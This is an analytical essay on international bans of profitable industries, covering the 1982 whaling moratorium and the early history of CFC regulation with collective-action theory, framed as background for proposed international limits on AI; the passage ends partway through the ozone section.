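# International bans on profitable industries: whaling, CFCs, tobacco and the prospects for AI

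## What the three agreements forbid, and how an industry can block a ban

An international ban on a profitable industry is an agreement among governments to stop or restrict a trade that firms want to continue. Three agreements come close to that description: the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco treaty. Firms with a lot of money at stake resisted each of them, and governments went ahead anyway. How governments did so is relevant to a newer proposal for a binding international limit on artificial intelligence (AI), which would also affect firms with a lot to lose.

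The three agreements are only loosely "bans". The whaling moratorium stopped most commercial whaling, and the Montreal Protocol ended the production of CFCs, with exceptions. The tobacco treaty restricts marketing and requires other controls but does not ban cigarettes.

### What each agreement forbids

The International Whaling Commission, a body of governments that works under a 1946 convention, sets the rule on whaling. Its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, which members adopted in 1982, state that commercial catch limits for all whale stocks "shall be zero" from the 1985/86 season. The rule is a moratorium, a suspension with no fixed end, and the same paragraph required the Commission to keep it under review and consider other limits by 1990. Several kinds of whaling stayed legal. NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, a US government summary,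 lists hunts by indigenous communities in Greenland, Russia, the United States and St. Vincent and the Grenadines, and catches under scientific permits. Norway whales commercially under an objection, the formal step by which a member exempts itself from a decision, and Iceland does so under a similar reservation. *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026), a report by the environmental news site Mongabay, notes that the vast majority of countries have nevertheless stopped whaling.

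The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* covers several families of chemicals, starting with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. Governments signed it on 16 September 1987 and originally agreed to cut CFCs by about half by the end of the century. Later meetings changed this to a complete phase-out. The current text limits each party (a state legally bound by the treaty) to a quarter of its 1986 level of CFC production and consumption from 1994, and to zero from 1996. Developing countries got more time. Uses that the parties agree are essential remain legal, as do recycled CFCs and CFCs that factories use up entirely in making other chemicals. The controls also exclude chemicals already inside finished products, so people could keep using the refrigerators they had.

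The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the details to later protocols, guidelines and national law. Parties must ban tobacco advertising and sponsorship as far as their constitutions allow, require large health warnings on packs, and protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces and public places. The convention still allows companies to make cigarettes and sell them to adults.

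The whaling and ozone agreements also differ in what a government can do after it loses a vote. A whaling nation could file an objection and keep whaling. Under the Montreal Protocol, a vote to tighten the timetable for a chemical already on the list binds every party. Such a vote needs a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. A whaling company that lost in the Commission could therefore still try to persuade its own government to object, whereas a CFC maker would have needed its government to leave the treaty.

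### Why a few firms can outweigh millions of people

Most proposed bans never reach a vote that an industry could lose. The standard explanation comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued, against the usual assumption, that a large group will not necessarily act on a common interest, even if every member is rational and would gain. One person's effort makes no noticeable difference to the result, and that person enjoys the benefit anyway if the others succeed. It therefore makes sense for each member to do nothing, unless somebody compels them to contribute or offers a separate reward that only contributors get. The problem is less severe in small groups, because a single member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify contributing.

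An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect is. Suppose a ban would cost five firms $200 million each and bring 100 million people a benefit worth $20 each. The firms would lose $1 billion and the public would gain $2 billion, so the ban should pass if only total gains and losses count. Now suppose a $50 million lobbying campaign would lower the ban's chance of passing from 60% to 30%, with each dollar reducing it by the same amount.

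For one firm, a 30-point drop in the chance of losing $200 million is worth $60 million, so it would pay for the entire $50 million campaign alone if it had to. If the five firms share the bill, each pays $10 million. Each dollar a firm contributes reduces its own expected loss by $1.20, whatever the other four do.

The public could cancel out the firms' campaign by spending 50 cents a person on its own. Each person would get back $6 in expected benefit, which is twice the firms' return per dollar. But one person who gives a dollar shifts the odds by only six billionths, and with $20 at stake, that is worth about a hundred-thousandth of a cent to them. So nobody gives, and the firms win even though they have half as much at stake as the public.

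The totals, $1 billion and $2 billion, do no work in this calculation. A contribution pays for itself when

*(what the contributor has at stake) × (change in the odds per dollar) > 1*,

and with these numbers the break-even stake is about $167 million. Each firm is above it and each citizen is far below. Spread the same $1 billion loss over 5,000 firms at $200,000 apiece and a dollar of lobbying returns about a tenth of a cent to the firm that spends it. An industry like that would struggle to defend itself, though its total loss has not changed. This is the difference between concentrated losers, a few firms, workers or states that each lose much, and diffuse losers, who each lose little and so rarely organise.

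Olson thought this described real industries. Most lines of business contain only a handful of firms, and of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers, vast groups with obvious common interests, had almost no comparable organizations. Melnick, a political scientist, applies this reasoning to pollution. Millions of people each gain a little from clean air, while a relatively small number of companies bear the cost, so one would expect lawmakers to hear too little from the public.

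There is plenty of environmental law, though this argument alone would lead us to expect hardly any. Olson's own book gives some of the reasons. Voting takes so little effort that people do it without weighing the benefit, so a public that will not pay for a lobby may still punish a politician. An industry is also strongest on narrow questions where it is the only organised force, and weaker once a question divides the whole country and other large organisations join in. Olson also conceded that his theory was not much use for studying philanthropic and religious bodies, whose members want something other than private gain, and groups that campaign to save whales look much like these.

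The political scientist James Q. Wilson built these exceptions into a more general scheme, which classifies policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few or on many. Paul Quirk, a former student of Wilson's, names the four resulting kinds of politics in *Jim Wilson* (The Regulatory Review, 2012).

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight it out | Entrepreneurial politics: organised losers face a public that somebody has to rouse |
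| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the winners lobby quietly and the payers hardly notice | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise |

A ban on a harmful product normally starts in the top right-hand cell. Olson's logic favours the industry most there, but Wilson pointed to measures from that cell that passed, such as the American car safety laws of the 1960s, which well-organised business groups opposed. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, sets out Wilson's account of how this can happen. A dramatic event, an unusual leader or years of press attention changes what the public regards as the government's business. Politicians then have much to gain and little to lose by taking up the cause. They attack an "evil", preferably one they can link to a particular company, and have little reason to compromise, since doing so would weaken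 the moral appeal that brought them support. Wilson also distinguished adopting a new policy from amending an old one. Adopting a ban may take an upheaval, even if ordinary bargaining can later loosen it.

Quirk objects that the grid ignores whether an issue divides the left from the right or cuts across both. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter for students of political analysis, raises an objection more useful for bans. It argues that politics can change who bears a policy's costs and who gets its benefits. The chapter therefore sorts issues by which side has organised, and advises anyone stuck in a losing cell to try to move the issue into another. A proposed ban can move to a different cell if some of the firms it covers stand to profit from it.

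### When firms gain from the rule

Suppose one of the five firms in the invented example owns a replacement for the banned product. The ban now brings that firm $300 million, which it collects by charging 100 million buyers $3 more each. Every dollar it spends on lobbying for the ban returns $1.80. The public is still $17 per person better off, and it benefits from the firm's lobbying without having to organise. The other four firms still have $800 million to defend, so the outcome is uncertain, but the issue has moved to the top left cell of Wilson's grid. If all five firms owned replacements, it would move to the bottom left, where measures pass most easily.

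Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell's *Self-Interest and Environmental Management* (1994) names the two ends of this range. A situation is "Olsonian" when the costs of a rule fall on a few and its benefits spread across many. It is "Stiglerian" when the regulated firms benefit and the costs are spread widely. The second term comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own advantage. A cap on output can work like a cartel, since it makes the product scarce, raises its price and keeps newcomers out. Economists usually count that as an abuse, but Oye and Maxwell argue that it can also protect a fishery or the atmosphere.

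Oye and Maxwell claim that Stiglerian rules are easier to agree on and tend to be stable, because the firms lobby for them and the people who pay for them barely notice. Olsonian rules tend to be unstable, because the losers keep fighting after the supporters have lost interest. Their remedy is compensation, which gives the losers a reason to accept the rule. In an earlier conference paper, *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests* (1993), they described this more bluntly as buying off the powerful losers who would otherwise undercut the system. They also acknowledged that when firms profit from a rule, they do so at the expense of consumers and would-be competitors.

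Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that limits on CFCs offered fewer than half a dozen big producers a more profitable market in replacement chemicals, and that this helps explain why DuPont, the largest of them, came to support limits. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners would pay several times more for the new chemicals, but these were a small part of a finished machine's price. Maxwell and Briscoe did not expect climate policy to go the same way, because its costs would be concentrated and its benefits dispersed.

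### Three questions to put to any ban

These arguments leave three questions to ask about any proposed ban.

1. Is there a substitute, meaning another product or method that does the same job for the buyer at a bearable cost?
2. Who loses, and how much does each of them lose?
3. Does any firm gain from the ban?

The answers depend on one another. A cheap substitute reduces the loss to buyers, but its effect on producers depends on who makes it. Some existing firms may come out ahead if they make it themselves, but if outsiders make it, the existing firms lose business to them and have a strong reason to fight the ban. The second question has to cover states as well as firms, because a treaty needs governments to join and stay, and a government with one large exporter at home may act much as that exporter wants.

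Three agreements cannot show which of the answers matters most. People study these three because governments concluded them, and successes alone cannot prove a cause. A good substitute in all three cases would mean little if the failed proposals had good substitutes too, and nobody can tell without examining those failures. There are also about as many possible explanations as cases, even before counting luck, public feeling or the state of the science.

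The three histories can still rule out some explanations. If one of the agreements passed without a substitute, then a substitute is not necessary, at least for an agreement of that strength. Similarly, if a company changed sides after its government had decided to act, the change did not cause the decision. The agreements range from a near-total stop to a set of marketing rules, so we can also ask whether the stronger ones had conditions that the weaker one lacked, though three cases are too few to give more than a suggestive answer.

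Oye and Maxwell developed their distinction from environmental cases that included the Montreal Protocol, so we would expect it to fit the CFC case. Maxwell also co-wrote the history of DuPont that fits the distinction so well. Tobacco is a fairer test because it is not an environmental case.

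## Whaling, 1946 to 1986: a shrinking industry is outvoted

Most of the whaling industry had disappeared before governments voted to stop it. Whalers killed nearly 70,000 whales a year in the early 1960s, but by 1982 the International Whaling Commission's limits allowed only about 14,000. Britain and the Netherlands had stopped whaling. Norway, where modern whaling began, had left the Antarctic and kept only a coastal hunt. The moratorium may therefore have done little more than end a dying industry, in which case it is a poor guide to stopping a thriving one.

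### What whalers sold, and what replaced it

In the first half of the twentieth century whalers mainly sold oil. Chemists discovered in 1905 that they could harden whale oil with hydrogen, which made it useful to soap makers. During the First World War it was the main source of glycerine for explosives, and from 1929 manufacturers could make a tasteless margarine from it. In *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, Holt, a fisheries scientist and prominent opponent of whaling, counts 41 factory ships in the Antarctic in the 1930/31 season, which turned more than 40,000 whales into 3.6 million barrels of oil. That was more oil than buyers wanted in a depression, and the price fell by more than half.

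Soap and margarine makers can harden many kinds of oil, so whale oil always had rivals. American farmers planted so much soya in the 1930s that by 1938 the United States had gone from importing fats and oils to exporting them, which helped push prices down again. Palm oil and soya oil eventually took over the market. Farmers supplied these substitutes, so whaling companies had nothing to gain from the change. Unilever was a partial exception in the 1930s, since it owned whaling ships but also traded other fats.

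Sperm whales produced a different oil, a liquid wax that stayed slippery under heat and pressure. Engineers used it in gearboxes and precision machinery, and it was harder to replace. *Whale Oil*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, argues that military uses helped keep whaling going after other fuels had replaced whale oil. The United States put the sperm whale on its endangered list in December 1970 and closed its market to the oil. Lubricant makers then turned to chemically treated fats and synthetic oils, and farmers began to plant jojoba, a desert shrub whose seed oil is very similar. This looks like a small case of induced innovation, in which a rule or a price prompts research and invention by making the old method more expensive.

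Meat became the main product after the oil trade declined. *Whaling as an interim oil supply industry* disputes the popular idea that Japan had always whaled for food. Japanese companies first sent ships to the Antarctic in the 1930s partly to sell oil to Europe, and they concentrated on meat there only when the oil was no longer profitable. After the war, whale meat nevertheless remained Japan's main source of animal protein until the mid-1960s, according to *The "Whale War" Between Japan and the United States* (Sumi, 1989), a legal article that argues Japan's side. Japanese families later had other meat to eat, but Sumi rejects the suggestion that imported beef could simply replace a food with such a long history in the country.

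### The fleets leave the Antarctic

The Commission, which first met in 1949, was supposed to keep whaling within safe limits. It set a single Antarctic limit in "blue whale units", where one blue whale counted the same as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Whalers could fill the limit with any mixture of species, and it made sense to hunt the biggest animals first. The original limit of 16,000 units came from three scientists who did not know how many whales there were. The Norwegian among them admitted that if the figure was too high, whaling would soon be over. Two historians of the industry, quoted by Holt, found that governments reduced the limit only after the fleets had been unable to fill it.

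Governments cut the Antarctic quota from 15,000 blue whale units to 10,000 for the 1963/64 season and to 4,500 two years later. They also banned hunting humpbacks and blue whales. Britain left the Antarctic at the end of the 1962/63 season, according to *A Preliminary Analysis of Coastal Minke Whaling in Norway* (Akamine, 2021). The Netherlands followed a year later, and Norway sent its last fleet in 1971/72.

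Some of those who left sold their factory ships and their shares of the catch to Japanese companies, which could earn more from each whale because they had customers for the meat. Japan had seven Antarctic expeditions in the early 1960s, but its industry soon shrank as well. In 1976 three fishing companies and three whaling companies merged their whaling operations into one firm, Nippon Kyodo Hogei. The Commission halved Japan's quotas the next year, and the new firm cut its fleets from three to one.

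A rough calculation suggests that whaling worldwide had annual sales of between $70 million and $350 million by 1982. This assumes that each of the 14,000 whales yielded four tonnes of meat, which sold for $1.25 to $6.25 a kilogram, or $5,000 to $25,000 a whale. If every $30,000 of sales supported one job, the industry employed roughly 2,000 to 12,000 people. The prices are guesses, but 14,000 whales are unlikely to have supported an industry worth billions. Many of the jobs were also seasonal. Norwegian coastal whalers, for example, were often fishermen who hunted minke whales in summer and caught fish for the rest of the year.

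### Why a sensible owner might kill the last whale

One possible explanation for why whalers destroyed their own business is that nobody owned the whales. If one company left a whale to breed, another would probably kill it. The 1946 convention made this worse by forbidding the Commission to divide the catch among fleets, so each fleet had reason to hurry. On this view, a single owner would have looked after the stock.

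The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that this is not necessarily true. Suppose somebody owns 10,000 whales that increase by 4% a year, and each dead whale brings a profit of $10,000. The owner can kill 400 a year, keep the stock steady and earn $4 million a year indefinitely. Or the owner can kill all 10,000 at once and bank the $100 million, which pays $8 million a year at 8% interest. Extermination is twice as profitable, and a higher price for whales would not change this, because it would raise both figures by the same proportion.

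Real populations grow at different rates depending on how crowded they are. In a standard model, a stock of *x* whales increases each year by *r* × *x* × (1 − *x*/*K*), where *K* is the number the ocean can support and *r* is the growth rate when whales are scarce. An owner should keep killing whales as long as the money from one more earns more interest than the whale would have added to future catches. If each whale costs the same to catch, the most profitable stock to keep is

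*(K ÷ 2) × (1 − interest rate ÷ r).*

Suppose an ocean has room for 200,000 whales, and the whale population has a growth rate of 8%. An owner who cares about the future as much as the present, and so uses an interest rate of zero, would keep 100,000 whales and kill 4,000 a year. At 4% interest, the owner would keep 50,000 and kill 3,000 a year. At 8% or more, the owner would do best to keep none.

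Clark added that whales become harder to find as they become rarer, so the owner will stop before the stock is gone if the last ones cost more to catch than they are worth. But whalers usually hunted several species at once, which weakens this protection, because a ship that covers its costs by catching common whales can also kill any rare ones it meets. The *Sierra*, a pirate whaling ship of the 1970s, mainly caught sei and Bryde's whales, but it also took blue, humpback and right whales when it had the chance.

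Clark's model seems to fit bowheads better than humpbacks. *Saving the Whales* (2004), a study of the eastern Arctic bowhead, found that a policy aimed only at profit could have saved the stock under the usual assumptions of fisheries models. But those assumptions did not suit the bowhead, and under more realistic ones no regulation could have both raised profits and preserved the stock. For humpbacks, *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) quotes the Commission's estimate that some populations have been recovering at about 10% a year. An owner facing 5% interest would have wanted to keep many of those whales, so competition between fleets seems to explain their near-destruction better than Clark's arithmetic does.

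### Did economics save the whales?

Schneider and Pearce (2005) argued that economics did more than the moratorium to save the whales. They used statistical methods to test how far scarcer whales, better substitutes, higher incomes and growing environmental concern explained the fall in twentieth-century catches. Scarcity and income mattered most. Scarcity made each whale more expensive to catch, and higher incomes reduced demand, although people usually buy more of a product as they get richer. Substitutes had a smaller effect. Regulation generally followed the fall in catches, so they concluded that catches would have dropped a long way without it.

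The dates support them, since total catches peaked in the early 1960s, and Britain and the Netherlands stopped whaling in the Antarctic almost a decade before any government proposed a worldwide moratorium. The history of the blue whale unit also fits, because a quota set in those units did not restrain the fleets when they could not catch enough whales to fill it.

These weights are uncertain, though, because incomes, substitutes and environmental concern all increased over the same decades, which makes their effects difficult to separate with any statistical method. People in richer countries can also afford other meat, so part of the effect of income may be an effect of substitutes. Regulation also sometimes came before the industry wanted to stop. The halving of Japan's quotas in 1977 seems to have forced its company to lay up two fleets it wanted to keep using.

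A bigger difficulty with the claim that economics "saved" the whales is that scarcity stopped the hunting of a species only after whalers had killed most of the animals. Whalers then moved on to the next species, so total catches went through cycles. The minke whale, much smaller than a blue whale, was the last in line. In 1971 the Commission's scientists described the Antarctic minke stock as essentially unexploited. The Commission set a limit of 5,000 for it in 1972 and had raised this to 8,102 by 1979. In 1982 minke whales were still plentiful, Japanese companies still had buyers for the meat, and several governments fought hard to keep hunting them. Economics can explain why the industry had become so small by then, but not why the hunt for minke whales stopped.

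The economic decline also weakened opposition to a ban, because a government with no whalers had much less reason to vote against one. By the late 1970s Britain, once one of the two leading whaling nations in the Antarctic, was asking for a moratorium.

### Ten years of failed votes

The campaign for a ban began outside the Commission. At the United Nations conference on the environment in Stockholm in June 1972, the United States proposed a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. The conference approved it by 53 votes to none, with Brazil, Japan and Spain abstaining. Later that month a committee of the Whaling Commission rejected the same idea by 7 votes to 4.

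Most of the governments at Stockholm had no whaling industry. The Commission had only 14 members, as its secretary Gambell (1992) recalls in *Whither Whaling?*, and a large share of them were whaling nations. These nations, on whom the losses would be concentrated, could therefore block measures in the Commission that they had no hope of blocking at Stockholm.

The American government had little to lose at home by making the proposal. The last American whaling company had finished its final expedition in 1971, and officials did not renew its licence. The State Department had opposed a moratorium because it expected trouble with Japan and the Soviet Union, but it gave way after strong criticism from environmental groups. Both houses of Congress had already asked for a moratorium. In terms of Wilson's grid, the policy's costs fell on a few people, nearly all of them foreigners. The exceptions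 were Native whaling communities in Alaska, and the American proposal covered only "commercial" whaling so that they could continue.

A moratorium needed three-quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Sumi's history gives the figures for five of the attempts.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 (committee) | 4 | 7 | 3 | 36% |
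| 1973 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 62% |
| 1980 | 13 | 9 | 2 | 59% |
| 1981 | 16 | 8 | 3 | 67% |
| 1982 | 25 | 7 | 5 | 78% |

In 1974 the two sides compromised on a system that sorted whale stocks into three categories and banned hunting of the most depleted. The United States stopped pressing for a moratorium but resumed in 1979, arguing that the system did not work. *Crucial vote on whaling today* (The Press, 1979) reported from that year's meeting that both conservationists and whaling nations gave a worldwide ban little chance.

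Between 1973 and 1982, supporters of a moratorium gained 17 votes and opponents gained two. The campaign won mainly by bringing in new members rather than by changing the minds of whaling governments.

### Who brought in the new members

Any country could join the Commission, whether it hunted whales or not. At the 1975 meeting the American commissioner stressed the importance of persuading non-whaling countries to join, and American diplomats worked to recruit them until 1982. Sumi describes the result as a manufactured majority. He names Monaco, Antigua and Barbuda, Saint Lucia and Senegal as members with no interest in whaling, and he complains that foreign environmentalists often represented such countries. His article is advocacy, but the membership figures support his general point. The Commission had 23 members in 1979, and 37 were present in 1982.

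Conservationists openly welcomed the newcomers. *Whaling Bans*, Fitter's report on the 1981 meeting for a wildlife journal, lists India, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent, Costa Rica and Uruguay as new members on the conservation side. The Seychelles led this group. It had already won a whale sanctuary in the Indian Ocean, and as a small island state it was harder to portray as a great power imposing its tastes on others.

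Some of the new members were whaling countries that the United States had pushed into joining. In December 1978 it threatened Chile, Peru and South Korea with trade sanctions unless they became members by the next annual meeting, according to *The International Whaling Commission and the North Atlantic Marine Mammal Commission* (1995), a legal study. All three joined. In 1982 Peru and South Korea voted against the moratorium and Chile abstained, but as members they had to follow the commission's rules or formally object to them.

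The threat was part of an effort to stop whaling outside the Commission's control. The *Sierra*, which had changed its name twice and its flag several times, carried Japanese inspectors and sold its meat to Japan. In 1979 the Commission told its members to stop importing whale products from non-members and to stop supplying them with whaling ships. Japan, the main market, made such imports illegal that July. These were non-party trade measures, treaty rules that restrict trade with states that have not joined. Without them, a moratorium among members might have moved the business to ships under non-members' flags.

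### The 1982 vote

Five proposals to end commercial whaling were on the agenda when the Commission met in Brighton in July 1982. According to a congressional staff report in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982), the leading anti-whaling governments had agreed on a plan beforehand. They thought a proposal from the Seychelles had the best chance because it gave whalers three years to adjust. They first tested a two-year version in committee, where it won 19 to 6. Britain, the United States, France and Australia then withdrew their own proposals, and the anti-whaling governments all backed the Seychelles proposal.

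The Seychelles worded its proposal as a catch limit of zero for every stock instead of a general prohibition. Anyone who later wanted to hunt a particular stock would therefore need a three-quarters majority to raise its limit, and a little over a quarter of the votes would be enough to keep the ban in place. The same voting rule had protected whalers for the previous ten years.

The plenary adopted the proposal by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions. Brazil, Iceland, Japan, Norway, Peru, South Korea and the Soviet Union voted against. Chile, China, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland abstained. Spain, which still had a whaling industry and had spoken against the ban in committee, voted for it. The margin was thin, although the congressional staff called it comfortable. If two of the abstaining countries had voted no, the proposal would have had 73.5% of the vote and failed to reach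 the required three-quarters.

Supporters of the ban made concessions for their majority. The three-year delay helped to reassure some delegations that feared the whaling nations would all walk out. After the vote, the Commission also set much higher limits for 1983 than its committee had recommended, by about 6,000 whales, and lifted a suspension on sperm whaling in the North Pacific. A delegate from a leading anti-whaling country said the limits were higher than they would have liked, but that they could accept them after winning the main vote.

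Different governments may have thought they were agreeing to different things. The congressional staff report said the decision would in effect end all commercial whaling. But Morishita, a Japanese fisheries scientist who defends whaling, has collected statements by supporters that describe a far more limited decision. The Seychelles said that its proposal concerned catch limits and was neither a ban nor a moratorium. Spain called it a temporary interruption. Governments that wanted whaling to end and governments that wanted a pause could both support a text that promised a review by 1990.

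### Did the decision have scientific grounds?

The whaling nations had a serious legal argument. The 1946 convention requires changes to catch limits to be "based on scientific findings" and to take account of the interests of consumers and the whaling industry. In 1972 the Commission's Scientific Committee said that science could not justify a blanket moratorium and that it wanted separate limits for separate stocks. A year later it repeated that it saw no biological need to stop all commercial whaling. The 1982 decision was not based on any recommendation from the committee. Canada, which had ended its own commercial whaling in 1972, also objected to the idea, telling the 1980 meeting that a total moratorium without scientific support was inconsistent with the convention.

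Their best example was the Antarctic minke whale. The Scientific Committee estimated in 1987 that the Southern Hemisphere had about 440,000 minke whales. Japan's last commercial expedition, in 1986/87, took 1,941, or less than half a percent of them. The bowhead, which Alaskan communities hunted, was in much greater danger. In 1979 the scientists said the only safe catch of bowheads from the Bering Sea was zero, but the United States asked for a quota for 1980 and got it. Sumi thought this showed that politics had decided the matter.

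Supporters of the ban answered that the science was not good enough to rely on. According to Fitter, the Commission's scientists admitted more readily in 1981 than before that their data were inadequate. Anti-whaling governments concluded that continuing was unsafe, while whaling governments concluded that there was no scientific reason to stop. In 1982 the Seychelles' commissioner accused some countries of withholding or falsifying data. The observer from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization thought that most remaining whaling was sustainable, but complained that governments were not sharing all their information.

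The suspicion was justified. In the 1990s Russian scientists revealed that Soviet fleets had killed well over 100,000 whales without reporting them, so the Commission had been working with false figures for decades. The whaling nations were probably right that the minke stock could support a modest hunt. Gambell agreed in 1992, when the Antarctic estimate was about 750,000. But opponents of whaling had good reason to doubt that the Commission could keep a hunt modest, given its record with almost every larger species.

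The convention did not set up a court to settle such disputes. A government that thought the decision was unlawful could file an objection.

### Objections and American fish

Members could exempt themselves from a decision by objecting within 90 days, under a clause that the United States itself had proposed when governments negotiated the convention. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected to the moratorium. Brazil, Iceland and South Korea had voted against it but did not object, so they had to comply. The ban therefore did not legally apply to Japan or the Soviet Union, the only two countries still sending fleets to the Antarctic.

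The Commission could not punish anyone, but the United States had two laws that could hurt a whaling nation's fishing industry. Under the Pelly Amendment of 1971, the Secretary of Commerce could certify that a country's nationals were undermining an international fishery conservation programme. The president could then ban fish imports from that country, but did not have to. The Secretary certified Japan and the Soviet Union in 1974 after both had exceeded a minke quota. President Ford declined to ban their fish, but both countries still agreed to keep to the next season's quotas.

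Congress decided this was too weak and passed the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment in 1979. Foreign boats needed an allocation from the US government to fish within 200 miles of the American coast, and the amendment automatically cut a certified country's allocation by at least half. If the country had not satisfied the Secretary within a year, it lost the rest. The threat of certification persuaded Spain to respect a quota on fin whales that same year.

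If Japan kept whaling, the American laws would hurt its fishing industry, which was much larger than its whaling industry. In the early 1980s, Japanese boats caught about a million tonnes of fish a year in American waters, mainly pollock off Alaska. Japan's whaling industry was down to one Antarctic fleet and some coastal boats. Three of the six companies that had combined their whaling operations in 1976 were fishing companies, for which whaling had become a minor business.

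Even so, the fishing industry did not become an ally of the ban. The Japan Fisheries Association joined the whalers in an American court case and argued that it broke international law to sanction a country that had lawfully objected. Sumi makes the same complaint, which has some merit because the United States was punishing Japan for using its right to object under the convention. No part of the industry seems to have switched sides. No whaling firm had a replacement to sell, and none is known to have campaigned for the moratorium.

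In November 1984, Japan promised the United States that it would stop commercial whaling by 1988 and keep within agreed limits until then. In return, the United States promised not to certify Japan. Conservation groups sued because they believed the law required certification as soon as Japan exceeded the Commission's quotas. The Justice Department defended the deal, arguing that a short period of limited whaling was acceptable if Japan then withdrew its objection. The conservation groups won in the lower courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court overturned those rulings by five votes to four in *Japan Whaling Association v. American Cetacean Society* (1986) and left the decision on certification to the Secretary of Commerce.

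Sumi writes that Japan withdrew its objection in 1984, but Japan only promised that year to withdraw it. The withdrawal took effect in steps during 1987 and 1988. Peru had also withdrawn its objection by then, while Norway and the Soviet Union kept theirs. Nippon Kyodo Hogei closed in November 1987, and Japan began a smaller hunt under scientific permits. The United States responded in 1988 by imposing the Packwood-Magnuson sanction after all, but the sanction had no practical effect because Japan's fishing allocation in American waters had already fallen to zero.

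## Ozone, 1974 to 1987: the largest CFC maker comes to support limits

Whaling was in decline when governments voted to stop it, but CFC sales were at a record high in 1974, when two chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and were growing again in 1987, when governments agreed to limit them. CFCs were cheap, nonflammable and nontoxic, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam, and used them to clean electronics. The American chemical company DuPont, which sold them as Freon, owned more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

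### A theory about spray cans

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and found that nearly all of the CFCs ever released were still there. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and his junior colleague Mario Molina wanted to know what would become of them. They started work in October 1973 and had an answer by Christmas, according to MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007). CFCs are too stable to react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until they meet sunlight strong enough to break them apart. This releases chlorine (Cl), which reacts with ozone (O₃) in two steps:

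Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first step destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to do it again, so a single atom can destroy a large number of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer would mean more skin cancer and cataracts, and probably poorer harvests.

Molina and Rowland published their theory in 1974 on the basis of calculations, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone. DuPont and other companies contributed $3 million to $5 million for research to test the theory, and the industry asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned about the cost of acting too soon. A DuPont spokesman said that businesses connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed more than 200,000 Americans.

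Those figures greatly overstated what a ban could destroy. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFCs as a product worth about a billion dollars a year, so most of the $8 billion probably came from companies that used CFCs. A refrigerator maker that has to switch coolants pays more but does not close down. But the figures did show how many businesses DuPont might recruit as allies.

In a newspaper advertisement in June 1975, DuPont also promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by depleting ozone. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, points out that a few weeks later a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "utter nonsense".

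### Why sprays went first

In the early 1970s, roughly two-thirds of all CFCs went into spray cans, where they pushed out the deodorant or polish. Sprays were also the easiest use to give up, because a hand pump could do the same job. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) describes the early bans on CFC sprays as essentially costless and finds no sign that they led to much research on replacements for other uses.

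Shoppers could also pressure spray makers without waiting for a law. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other consumer goods companies did the same, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Johnson Wax's decision made it much harder to argue that the country needed CFC sprays. It was not quite industry defection, in which a firm publicly supports binding limits that others in its industry oppose, because Johnson Wax was a customer of the CFC industry and was not asking for a law.

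Legislators soon followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays, New York required warning labels, and in 1978 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most spray cans. Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also acted. West Germany asked for a ban across the European Community, but the other members did not agree.

The American ban left CFC makers with factories that could produce far more than they could sell. DuPont had to give its biggest customers large discounts, and for more than a decade CFC prices rose no faster than inflation. Meanwhile, Britain's ICI and France's Atochem went on supplying European spray makers. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20% of the world market.

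DuPont had worked on a propellant less harmful to ozone, but the ban came too quickly for the company to bring it to market. Its managers thought the public was more afraid than the evidence justified. They had also learned that if one country acted alone, its companies could lose business while foreign competitors did not.

### The rules stall

In 1980 the EPA proposed to control the other uses of CFCs and eventually ban them altogether. The National Academy of Sciences had recently predicted that CFCs would destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby group for makers and large users, to fight the proposal, which went no further.

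Dugoua credits the industry with blocking it. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the industry needed to lobby, because most Americans had stopped worrying about ozone once CFCs were out of their spray cans. Ronald Reagan, who became president in 1981, was hostile to new regulation. The scientific case also seemed to weaken when the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of ozone loss to between 2% and 4% in 1982 and 1983.

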